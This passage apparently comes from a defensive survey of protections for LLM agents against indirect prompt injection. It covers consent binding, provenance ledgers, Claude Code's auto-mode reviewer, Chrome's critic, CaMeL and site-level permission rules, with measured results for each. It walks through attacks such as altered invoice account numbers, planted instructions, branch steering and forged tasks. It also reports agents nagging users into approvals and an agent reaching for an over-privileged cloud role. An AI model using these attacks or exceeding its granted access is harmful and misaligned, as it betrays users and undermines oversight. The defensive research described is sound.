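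With the card, the models also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test materials contained placeholder text instead of real messages. The researchers estimate that the rate would be about 2% without those cases.

A phone and a trusted display on the agent's own computer gave the same result in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed only because the phone version offered standing grants. But the tests didn't include an attack on the computer's display, the main attack the phone is meant to withstand, so the experiment doesn't show that a second device is unnecessary.

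Binding also did little against repeated requests. Even with limits on the number of requests, an agent that kept asking got a simulated, imperfect user to approve a harmful action in 45% to 60% of trials. Each time, the approval was correctly bound to the harmful action.

### When every step looks acceptable

The auditor example comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the individual invoice lines into a file. Later, the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has permitted the mail tool and the recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. A prompt that described this step accurately and bound the approval to it would not reveal the problem.

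In the researchers' solution, a trusted program keeps a ledger that records each of the agent's tool calls and tracks which data went into which file. If the agent builds a report from invoice lines and later copies it, the ledger still links the copy to those lines. Before an important action, the program works out the combined effect of the agent's actions and compares it with the user's original instruction. It classifies the action as allowed, forbidden or, if the records are incomplete, unknown.

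The ledger can work as an automatic gate that blocks forbidden and unknown actions without asking anyone. It was tested with two small language models, each in 120 runs with an attack and 120 without. The number of runs with unauthorised actions fell from 52 to 6 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. The gate also stopped some legitimate work, as the number of harmless tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106.

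The program needed a record of earlier steps to detect violations that depended on them. In a separate test, it detected 69 of 80 such violations, but only 48 without the links between files and 16 without its memory of the accumulated state. When some records were missing, it detected 51, and blocking every unknown action in that condition reduced the completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%. Missing records are a serious limitation for agents that use outside services, because a ledger on the user's side cannot record what happens inside those services.

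The researchers also tested whether the ledger helps people decide. They assigned 80 volunteers to four kinds of prompt, 20 to each. Each person answered 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the person saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
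| Details, original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information arranged by the ledger, with the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The ledger group approved fewer harmful requests than the group with the ordinary log, but the difference may be due to chance. After statistical adjustment, the estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer, with a 95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, each group approved 7 of 30 requests.

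The larger difference was between a short description and a full log, which suggests that people mainly needed the missing information. People shown only the exact details approved 43.3% of harmful requests, which is unsurprising because about two-thirds of the violations depended on earlier steps that those details did not show.

People would probably miss more violations in ordinary use. Half the requests in the study were harmful, and the experiments described earlier suggest that people look less carefully when harmful requests are rare. The study also gave participants correct statements about the combined effect. The researchers have not yet tested whether people notice when the ledger is wrong, and they warn that a confident but false summary could mislead people.

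### Effects that change or cannot be predicted

A transfer of 240 euros to a fixed account has a predictable effect, but the effects of many other actions depend on what happens before they run. Suppose a user approves a command to delete all expired bookings, and more bookings expire before it runs. The command has not changed, so its digest still matches the approval, but it now deletes bookings that the user never considered.

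*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* (2026) calls this "stale consent". In a test with 1,377 actions proposed by language models, approving the tool, the session or the action's inputs led to unsafe, broader effects in 7.8% of cases. The paper's system, EffectGuard, first simulates the action and asks the user to approve the result, such as a list of specific bookings. Just before carrying out the action, it checks that the effect has not become broader. In the test, EffectGuard allowed no unsafe effects and blocked no harmless ones.

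An approval can cover an action's result only if the program can simulate the action. A database can list the rows that a command would delete, but nobody can reliably simulate how an outside company will respond to an email or what newly installed software will do next month. The user can still approve the exact message or software version, but without knowing what will result.

Even when a prompt shows the exact command that will run, the user may not understand it. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system that requires separate authority for an action's inputs, its effect and its execution at that moment. The last requirement would stop a page from causing a second payment by persuading the agent to try again. For shell commands, database queries and code changes, a separate program called a validator has to decide which effects are acceptable.

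In 400 runs with coding agents, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised actions, and the agents safely completed 231 tasks. But the system does not guarantee that the validator's rules are right. If the rules permit a harmful change, the system will ensure that exactly that change is made.

Someone who cannot judge a command gains little from seeing it in full. As with Bybit's transaction data, a plain-language translation helps only if the user can trust it. Giving the agent narrower tools where possible would be safer, because ordinary code can accurately describe a request like "Delete these three files" and most people can judge it.

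### An accurate display of a steered choice

A page can also influence the agent's choice before the program writes any approval record. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the best printer for under 200 euros, and planted reviews persuade it to choose a poor one. The prompt correctly shows the printer, the shop and the price. The user gets the printer they approved, but would have wanted a different one if the reviews had been honest.

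Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, call protection against this "judgment integrity". They write the agent's decision as J(q, d), where q is the user's request and d is the outside material the agent reads. If someone adds text δ that does not change the correct answer, the decision should stay the same:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Praise planted on a web page doesn't make a printer better, so it should not affect which printer an agent buys. Defences that restrict the agent's tool calls can still let this happen, because the agent can buy the wrong printer without making a forbidden call.

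The altered invoice falls outside even this definition. The false account number is relevant text, because the user told the agent to take the number from the page. An agent could ignore every attempt at persuasion and still pay the attacker. Hossain and colleagues' ledger would not help either, because it would show that the number came from the supplier's invoice, as the user intended.

ASU's card can help a little because it flags first-time recipients. If the user has paid this supplier before, a new-account warning is a good reason to phone the supplier on a number not taken from the invoice. If the supplier is new, its genuine account would produce the same warning.

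## Can checks other than the user's approval stop a redirected agent?

An agent program can also check actions without asking the user. A second model can review each action, or ordinary code can enforce fixed rules. The second model can assess an action that nobody foresaw, but an attacker may be able to mislead it. Code enforces its rules whatever text a web page contains, but someone has to choose the right rules before the agent reads the page.

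### What Claude Code's reviewer receives

Auto mode in Claude Code has two layers, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The first scans web pages, files and other tool results before the agent reads them. If text looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the program adds a warning, but the agent still receives the text.

The second layer reviews what the agent is about to do. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder need no review. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go to the reviewer unless a narrow rule already allows them. Auto mode sets aside broader rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the review.

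The reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot influence the reviewer to approve a bad action, and removes tool results because they may contain an attacker's text. If a page redirects the agent to send the user's passwords to an outside server, the reviewer doesn't receive the page, but it can still detect that the agent is about to send the passwords there and that the user asked for something else.

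However, the reviewer cannot tell where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. With the altered invoice, the reviewer would see a request to pay a supplier 240 euros and a transfer of 240 euros, with nothing to suggest that someone had changed the account number on the page.

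The reviewer's instructions say to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. Read strictly, they would block a payment to the genuine account as well as the payment to the false one, while a looser reading would allow both.

Anthropic writes these instructions and supplies more than twenty default rules on what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside, or weakening security settings. Users can change the rules, add exceptions and list the systems they trust. The reviewer should never approve sending secrets or private code outside, even if the user asks for it in the conversation. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

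After a block, the agent receives the reason and either looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. Repeated blocks bring back the ordinary prompts, or stop the program if no user is present.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

The reviewer works in two stages. A quick filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons about the action at more length and may clear it. Anthropic measured the errors on an earlier version:

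| | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real ones | Dangerous actions missed, of 52 real ones | Data leaks missed, of 1,000 artificial ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the wrong blocks but roughly triples the misses. Anthropic accepted this because a reviewer that blocked one harmless action in twelve would constantly interrupt the work. The low rate of wrong blocks suggests that the reviewer did not score 89% in the tester study by blocking nearly everything, although the two tests probably used different versions.

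The 52 dangerous actions came from sessions in which the agent had overstepped on its own, so the 17% does not measure resistance to attackers. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might interpret a request to "clean up" some code as permission to overwrite the project's history. An attacker who redirects an agent during a vaguely worded task could benefit from the same mistake.

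Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

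Anthropic said in an update dated 22 October 2026 that it would make auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### The critic in Chrome

Gemini in Chrome has a similar reviewer, the User Alignment Critic. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) explains that one model reads pages and proposes each action, and the critic then decides whether the action serves the user's goal. The critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content. If the critic rejects the action, the first model makes a new plan and can return control to the user after repeated failures.

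Parker says that web content cannot "directly" poison the critic. A page that has redirected the first model can still do so indirectly, by influencing the action that the critic evaluates. If the description of a payment includes the account number, the critic receives the attacker's number but has nothing to compare it with.

Besides the critic, Chrome uses ordinary code to check a list of sensitive sites, and the agent must ask the user before it opens a bank's site. The agent also asks before signing in with a saved password, and tries to pause before payments, messages and other serious actions. In the invoice case, the user would therefore get a prompt before the agent reached the bank and probably another before the transfer.

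Berschadski (2026) says in *Future Mode Part 2* that the critic vetoes a hijacked agent's action "instantly" and that Chrome requires human approval for financial transactions. Both writers work for Google, and neither reports how many attacks the critic stops or how many useful actions it blocks.

### Seventy-two attempts to redirect an agent

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which has its own automated reviewer, Auto-review. The testers ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a leak of private data or financial fraud.

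| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The models alone already resisted nearly every attack on Claude Code. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing left to stop, and the absence of successful attacks with it on is much stronger evidence about the models than about the reviewer. Codex's reviewer had more attacks to stop, and successful attacks fell from about 137 in 720 attempts to 42, a reduction of more than two-thirds.

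The testers had tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not part of the comparison. The attacks were new to all the tested models, and Trajectory Labs kept the scenarios from Anthropic. This makes the comparison fairer. However, a determined attacker would tune an attack on the model and reviewer in use, and might succeed more often.

OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% is for an older version. Both agents also used browser tools that Trajectory Labs built, so the test did not cover the protections in the companies' own browser extensions, or any weaknesses like those LayerX found in Claude's extension.

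### For and against a model's judgement

The best argument for a reviewer is that it can handle cases nobody wrote a rule for. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to use a role with full control of the company's cloud account. The reviewer detected that this went far beyond the request. A fixed rule could forbid that role, but its author would have to anticipate every other role that was too powerful for a given request.

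The argument against using a model as the reviewer is that it can be misled too. Michael and Roesner note that model-based guards are vulnerable to adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies the defence and adjusts. Hiding web pages from the reviewer removes the easiest way to mislead it, but it still has to trust the user's messages, so a forged task like those used against the Claude extension could deceive it.

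Chrome for Developers also suggests using a critic to check that an agent gives a tool only the personal details it needs. This seems a good use of a model, because the necessary details vary by task and would be hard to list in a fixed rule.

### Following the account number to the payment

Information-flow control is a deterministic way to track where data came from. Code labels each piece of data and carries the labels along when a program copies or combines the data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes two common pairs of labels: trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and public (L) or secret (H).

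A value made from several others takes the less trusted label and the more secret one:

T ⊔ U = U and L ⊔ H = H

In the invoice example, the user asked for a payment of 240 euros but left the account number to the page:

| Value | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to make one transfer | The user's task | Trusted |
| The amount, 240 euros | The user's task | Trusted |
| The text of the invoice | The supplier's page | Untrusted |
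| The payee's account number | The text of the invoice | Untrusted |

CaMeL, a design associated with Google DeepMind, combines such labels with two separate models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. For the invoice, the steps would be:

1. A planning model reads the user's task and the descriptions of the available tools, but no web pages. It writes a short program that reads the invoice, finds the account number and transfers 240 euros to it.
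2. Ordinary code runs the program. A second model reads the invoice and returns the account number. This model is "quarantined", meaning that it has no tools and cannot change the program. Its answer keeps the untrusted label.
3. Before the transfer, the code compares the labels on the amount and account number with a policy, and allows or blocks the payment.

If the page contains an instruction to forward the user's mail, the agent doesn't forward it, because the program contains no such step. A page may affect which of the planned steps run, but it cannot add a new one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity.

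The false account number enters a transfer that the user requested, so the attack does not need a new step. Only the policy in the third step can stop the payment. For example, the policy might require the account number to come from the user or from a list of saved payees. Like the saved-payee rule described earlier, this would also stop the first payment to a new supplier.

The program would then have to abandon the payment or prompt the user. The labels would make that prompt more useful, because it could accurately show that the number came only from the supplier's page.

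Secrecy labels protect against a different attack, in which the agent leaks private data. If the agent reads the user's bank balance, the code marks the balance as secret, and a policy can then stop the agent from entering it on the supplier's page. SOPGuard does something similar with labels that name each site.

CaMeL causes a comparatively modest increase in failed tasks on AgentDojo, according to Peters-Gill and colleagues. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) also reports a "modest loss in utility" there for FIDES, a related system. AgentDojo's tools have clear names and inputs, so its tasks suit these designs better than most websites do.

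Whoever builds the agent usually writes the policies. Michael and Roesner point out that CaMeL and FIDES use the same fixed policies for all users of a product. One policy might let an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. That would frustrate someone who books through a small travel company, and would still allow too much for someone who never wants an agent to share their passport details.

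*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also points out that CaMeL's programs use a limited form of Python, which makes it hard to determine in advance where data can go. The paper recommends a simpler language designed for security.

### Plans for screens the planner cannot see

A browser agent often acts by clicking on a page instead of calling a specific tool such as "transfer money", and the same kind of click might pay a bill or delete a message. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*.

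Their planning model still writes the whole program before any model looks at the screen, so it has to prepare for many possibilities, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. While the program runs, a quarantined model looks at the screen and answers questions about it, and code uses those answers to choose the next planned step. Plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four in AgentDojo. Roughly half of a plan's steps never ran.

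On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the system kept at most 57% of leading models' performance, though some smaller models improved by up to 19%. A task counted as completed if at least one of a set number of attempts succeeded, so a user with only one attempt might get worse results.

The system also left out CaMeL's policies, because the effect of a click cannot be determined from the click alone. Without those policies, nothing would stop the payment to the false account. If the bank offered a transfer tool through WebMCP, the code could check the named amount and recipient.

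An attacker can also influence which planned step the program takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In their example, an advertisement looks like a cookie notice, so the agent clicks it during a step the planner had prepared. They tried two checks, comparing the screenshot with the page's code and consulting a second model, and built attacks that exposed weaknesses in both.

### When one agent instructs another

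CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents that each used CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work, and one sent messages. The attacker controlled only some text in the database.

The coordinating agent handled that text as untrusted, but then included it in its instructions to the messaging agent without the untrusted label. The messaging agent treated the whole message as its user's request and sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

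The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data separately and keeps the labels on the data. In their wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The gap between agents is real, but ordinary CaMeL already stopped most of these attacks. Agents using multi-CaMeL also completed fewer tasks, though only modestly fewer with the strongest models.

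The same problem arises in Claude Code when one agent gives work to another. The second agent's reviewer would treat the instruction as a message from the user, so auto mode checks it before the handover, while it can still be identified as written by an agent. Auto mode also checks the second agent's actions before that agent returns its results, but only adds a warning if it finds something suspicious.

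### Labels for the parts of a page

*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works out what each part of a page is for. While an agent is ordering a tie, the system can then stop it from opening the account settings, even if a malicious review tells the agent to open them.

A web page is a tree of nested elements. For each button, link or form field, a model receives only the user's task and the elements that lead to that control from the top of the tree, and decides whether the task needs the control. A malicious review elsewhere on the page cannot influence the decision, because the model does not receive it.

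Sometimes the path itself contains an outsider's text, so a second process reveals the path one layer at a time and looks for signs of user-written content, such as a "Reviews" heading. Once it finds one, it marks everything in that section as coming from users, and nothing deeper in it can get a more trusted label. Another model, which sees only the task, decides which kinds of content the agent needs.

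Ordinary code enforces these decisions. It removes content that the task does not need and makes other parts read-only. When the two processes produce different decisions about a control, the code applies the stricter one. The agent's later actions must pass the same check, so the agent cannot click a control that the code has disabled.

Villa and colleagues examined 90,408 places on real pages where outsiders could add text. Only 1.2% led to something an agent could click or fill in, and 0.1% did so without an earlier sign that the content came from an outsider. Models labelled most of this sample, so the figures depend partly on the models' accuracy.

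The researchers then tested Prismata on copies of shopping, forum and other sites, using three kinds of malicious pop-up. They counted an attack as successful if the agent interacted with the malicious content.

| | Without Prismata | With Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 85.5% | 0.7% |
| Tasks completed during an attack | 4.5% | 23.0% |
| Tasks completed with no attack | 29.9% | 26.6% |

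The agent completed fewer than a third of the tasks even without Prismata, so the loss of 3.3 percentage points means it failed about one in nine of the tasks it could normally complete. For a set of 20 tasks, the estimated cost of running the models rose from $1.11 to $1.62, even though Prismata reused earlier labels.

The main results come from one type of attack. On WASP, a separate test of injection attacks, one of 21 attempts succeeded without Prismata and none succeeded with it, a difference too small to show much. Villa and colleagues also compared the models' labels with an expert's on 20 page views. The best-scoring model allowed very little that the expert would have blocked, but it removed about 17% of what the expert would have allowed.

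Website owners don't have to write any rules for Prismata, and users don't have to approve anything during the task. If Prismata wrongly disables a button, the agent must find another way to do the task or fail. If a task requires the agent to read outsiders' content and have permission to act on it, Prismata can do little to separate the two.

Prismata assumes that the site's own code is trustworthy. It does not cover an attacker who can run a script in the supplier's page, and such an attacker could presumably change the structure that the labels depend on. An attacker who could change only the account number would probably still succeed, because the number appears in a part of the page that belongs to the supplier and is needed for the task.

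### Limits on where the agent can act

A simpler precaution is to limit which sites an agent can use and what it can do there. Chrome's origin sets, which Parker describes, limit the sites. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) limits the requests an agent can send to each site. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a file in which site owners state what agents may do.

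| | Chrome's origin sets | ceLLMate | Permission manifests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | A model chooses relevant sites for each task | Site developers or other trusted parties write them, and a model selects from them | The site's owner |
| What enforces them | Chrome | A browser extension | The agent's browser software, if its developer supports them |
| Cost in failed tasks | No published figure | Not measured directly, but the model chose the wrong rules for up to 6% of test tasks in each category | Not measured |
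| When the user decides | Before certain sensitive sites and actions | Once, before the agent starts | Whenever the site requires confirmation |

#### Chrome's origin sets

Chrome's design has one set of sites that the agent may read and another where it may also click and type. In the invoice example, the supplier's site could be in the first set and the bank's site in the second. The agent could then make the payment, which the strict rule that Trail of Bits suggested would block, but it still couldn't type the bank balance into the supplier's page.

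The model that chooses the sites does not see untrusted web content. If a page contains a frame from a site outside the chosen sets, Chrome withholds that frame from the agent. When the agent writes a web address itself, ordinary code also allows only known public addresses, because an address can carry private information to an attacker.

Chrome's first version had only the set of sites where the agent could both read and act. The supplier's page would have been in that set, so the limit would not have kept the bank balance off the page. In University of Washington tests in early 2026, Gemini in Chrome could also read a frame from another site. It is unclear from those tests whether the site limits were active at the time or whether Chrome had judged the frame relevant.

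#### Requests with a known meaning

ceLLMate checks the requests that a browser sends to a site's server. A click may have no fixed meaning, but the request it causes often does, such as "place order" or "add a comment". The site publishes a list that matches requests to actions, and developers or other trusted parties write rules for them. A rule could allow purchases below $50, and a counter could stop the agent from making two purchases of $49.

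In ceLLMate, a model selects the rules for each task without seeing any web page. The user can then review and change them before the agent starts. If the task does not name the sites involved, ceLLMate grants no access, so the user has to write a more specific request.

Three leading models selected the correct rules for more than 94% of tasks in each category. On shopping tasks with limits such as a maximum price, they got both the rules and the values right in 81% to 97% of cases, so the user has good reason to read the amounts before confirming.

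Meng and colleagues also tested 12 attacks on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. They used scripts that carried out the attacker's goals directly, as a completely hijacked agent might. ceLLMate blocked all 12, but every attack required an action that the rules did not allow. The rules did allow the agent to post comments, so an attacker could still have used a comment to reveal private information.

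The checks made browsing 7% to 15% slower, depending on how many requests the site's list contained. Preparing the list may be a greater burden. The researchers wrote entries for 51 GitLab functions by hand, and a site has to update its list when those functions change.

For the invoice, the user might approve one transfer of up to 240 euros. This would limit the loss, but the user would decide before the agent had read the account number, as with plan approval. ceLLMate also does not track where an account number came from.

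If an attacker takes over the supplier's site during the task, ceLLMate can stop the agent from opening an unrelated mail account, but it can't stop the site from misusing an action the user has already allowed. An attacker who controlled the whole site before the task began might also replace the site's list and rules, a case Meng and colleagues exclude. Some rules depend on values taken from the page, such as the shopping total, and a malicious script could display a false amount there.

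#### Rules that a site publishes

A permission manifest is a file of rules that a site publishes for visiting agents. The rules might forbid clicking a certain button, limit how often agents can post, or require a person to confirm an order. The agent's browser software can enforce these rules with ordinary code because they refer to specific page elements.

A manifest can also contain guidelines in ordinary language, such as a rule against sending unwanted messages. The agent's model has to interpret these, so it may ignore or misunderstand them. Marro and colleagues warn that a malicious site could use these guidelines to redirect the agent, and recommend treating them as untrusted text.

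The system is voluntary and is mainly meant to help honest sites and well-behaved agents cooperate, so that sites do not have to block every agent. Marro and colleagues did not test whether it prevents attacks or causes tasks to fail.

A manifest on the bank's site could still help with the altered invoice by requiring the user to confirm any transfer. The supplier's page could not change that rule, so the user would have a chance to check the account number. If the attacker had taken over the bank's site instead, they could remove the requirement, and an agent that relied only on the manifest would make the transfer without asking.
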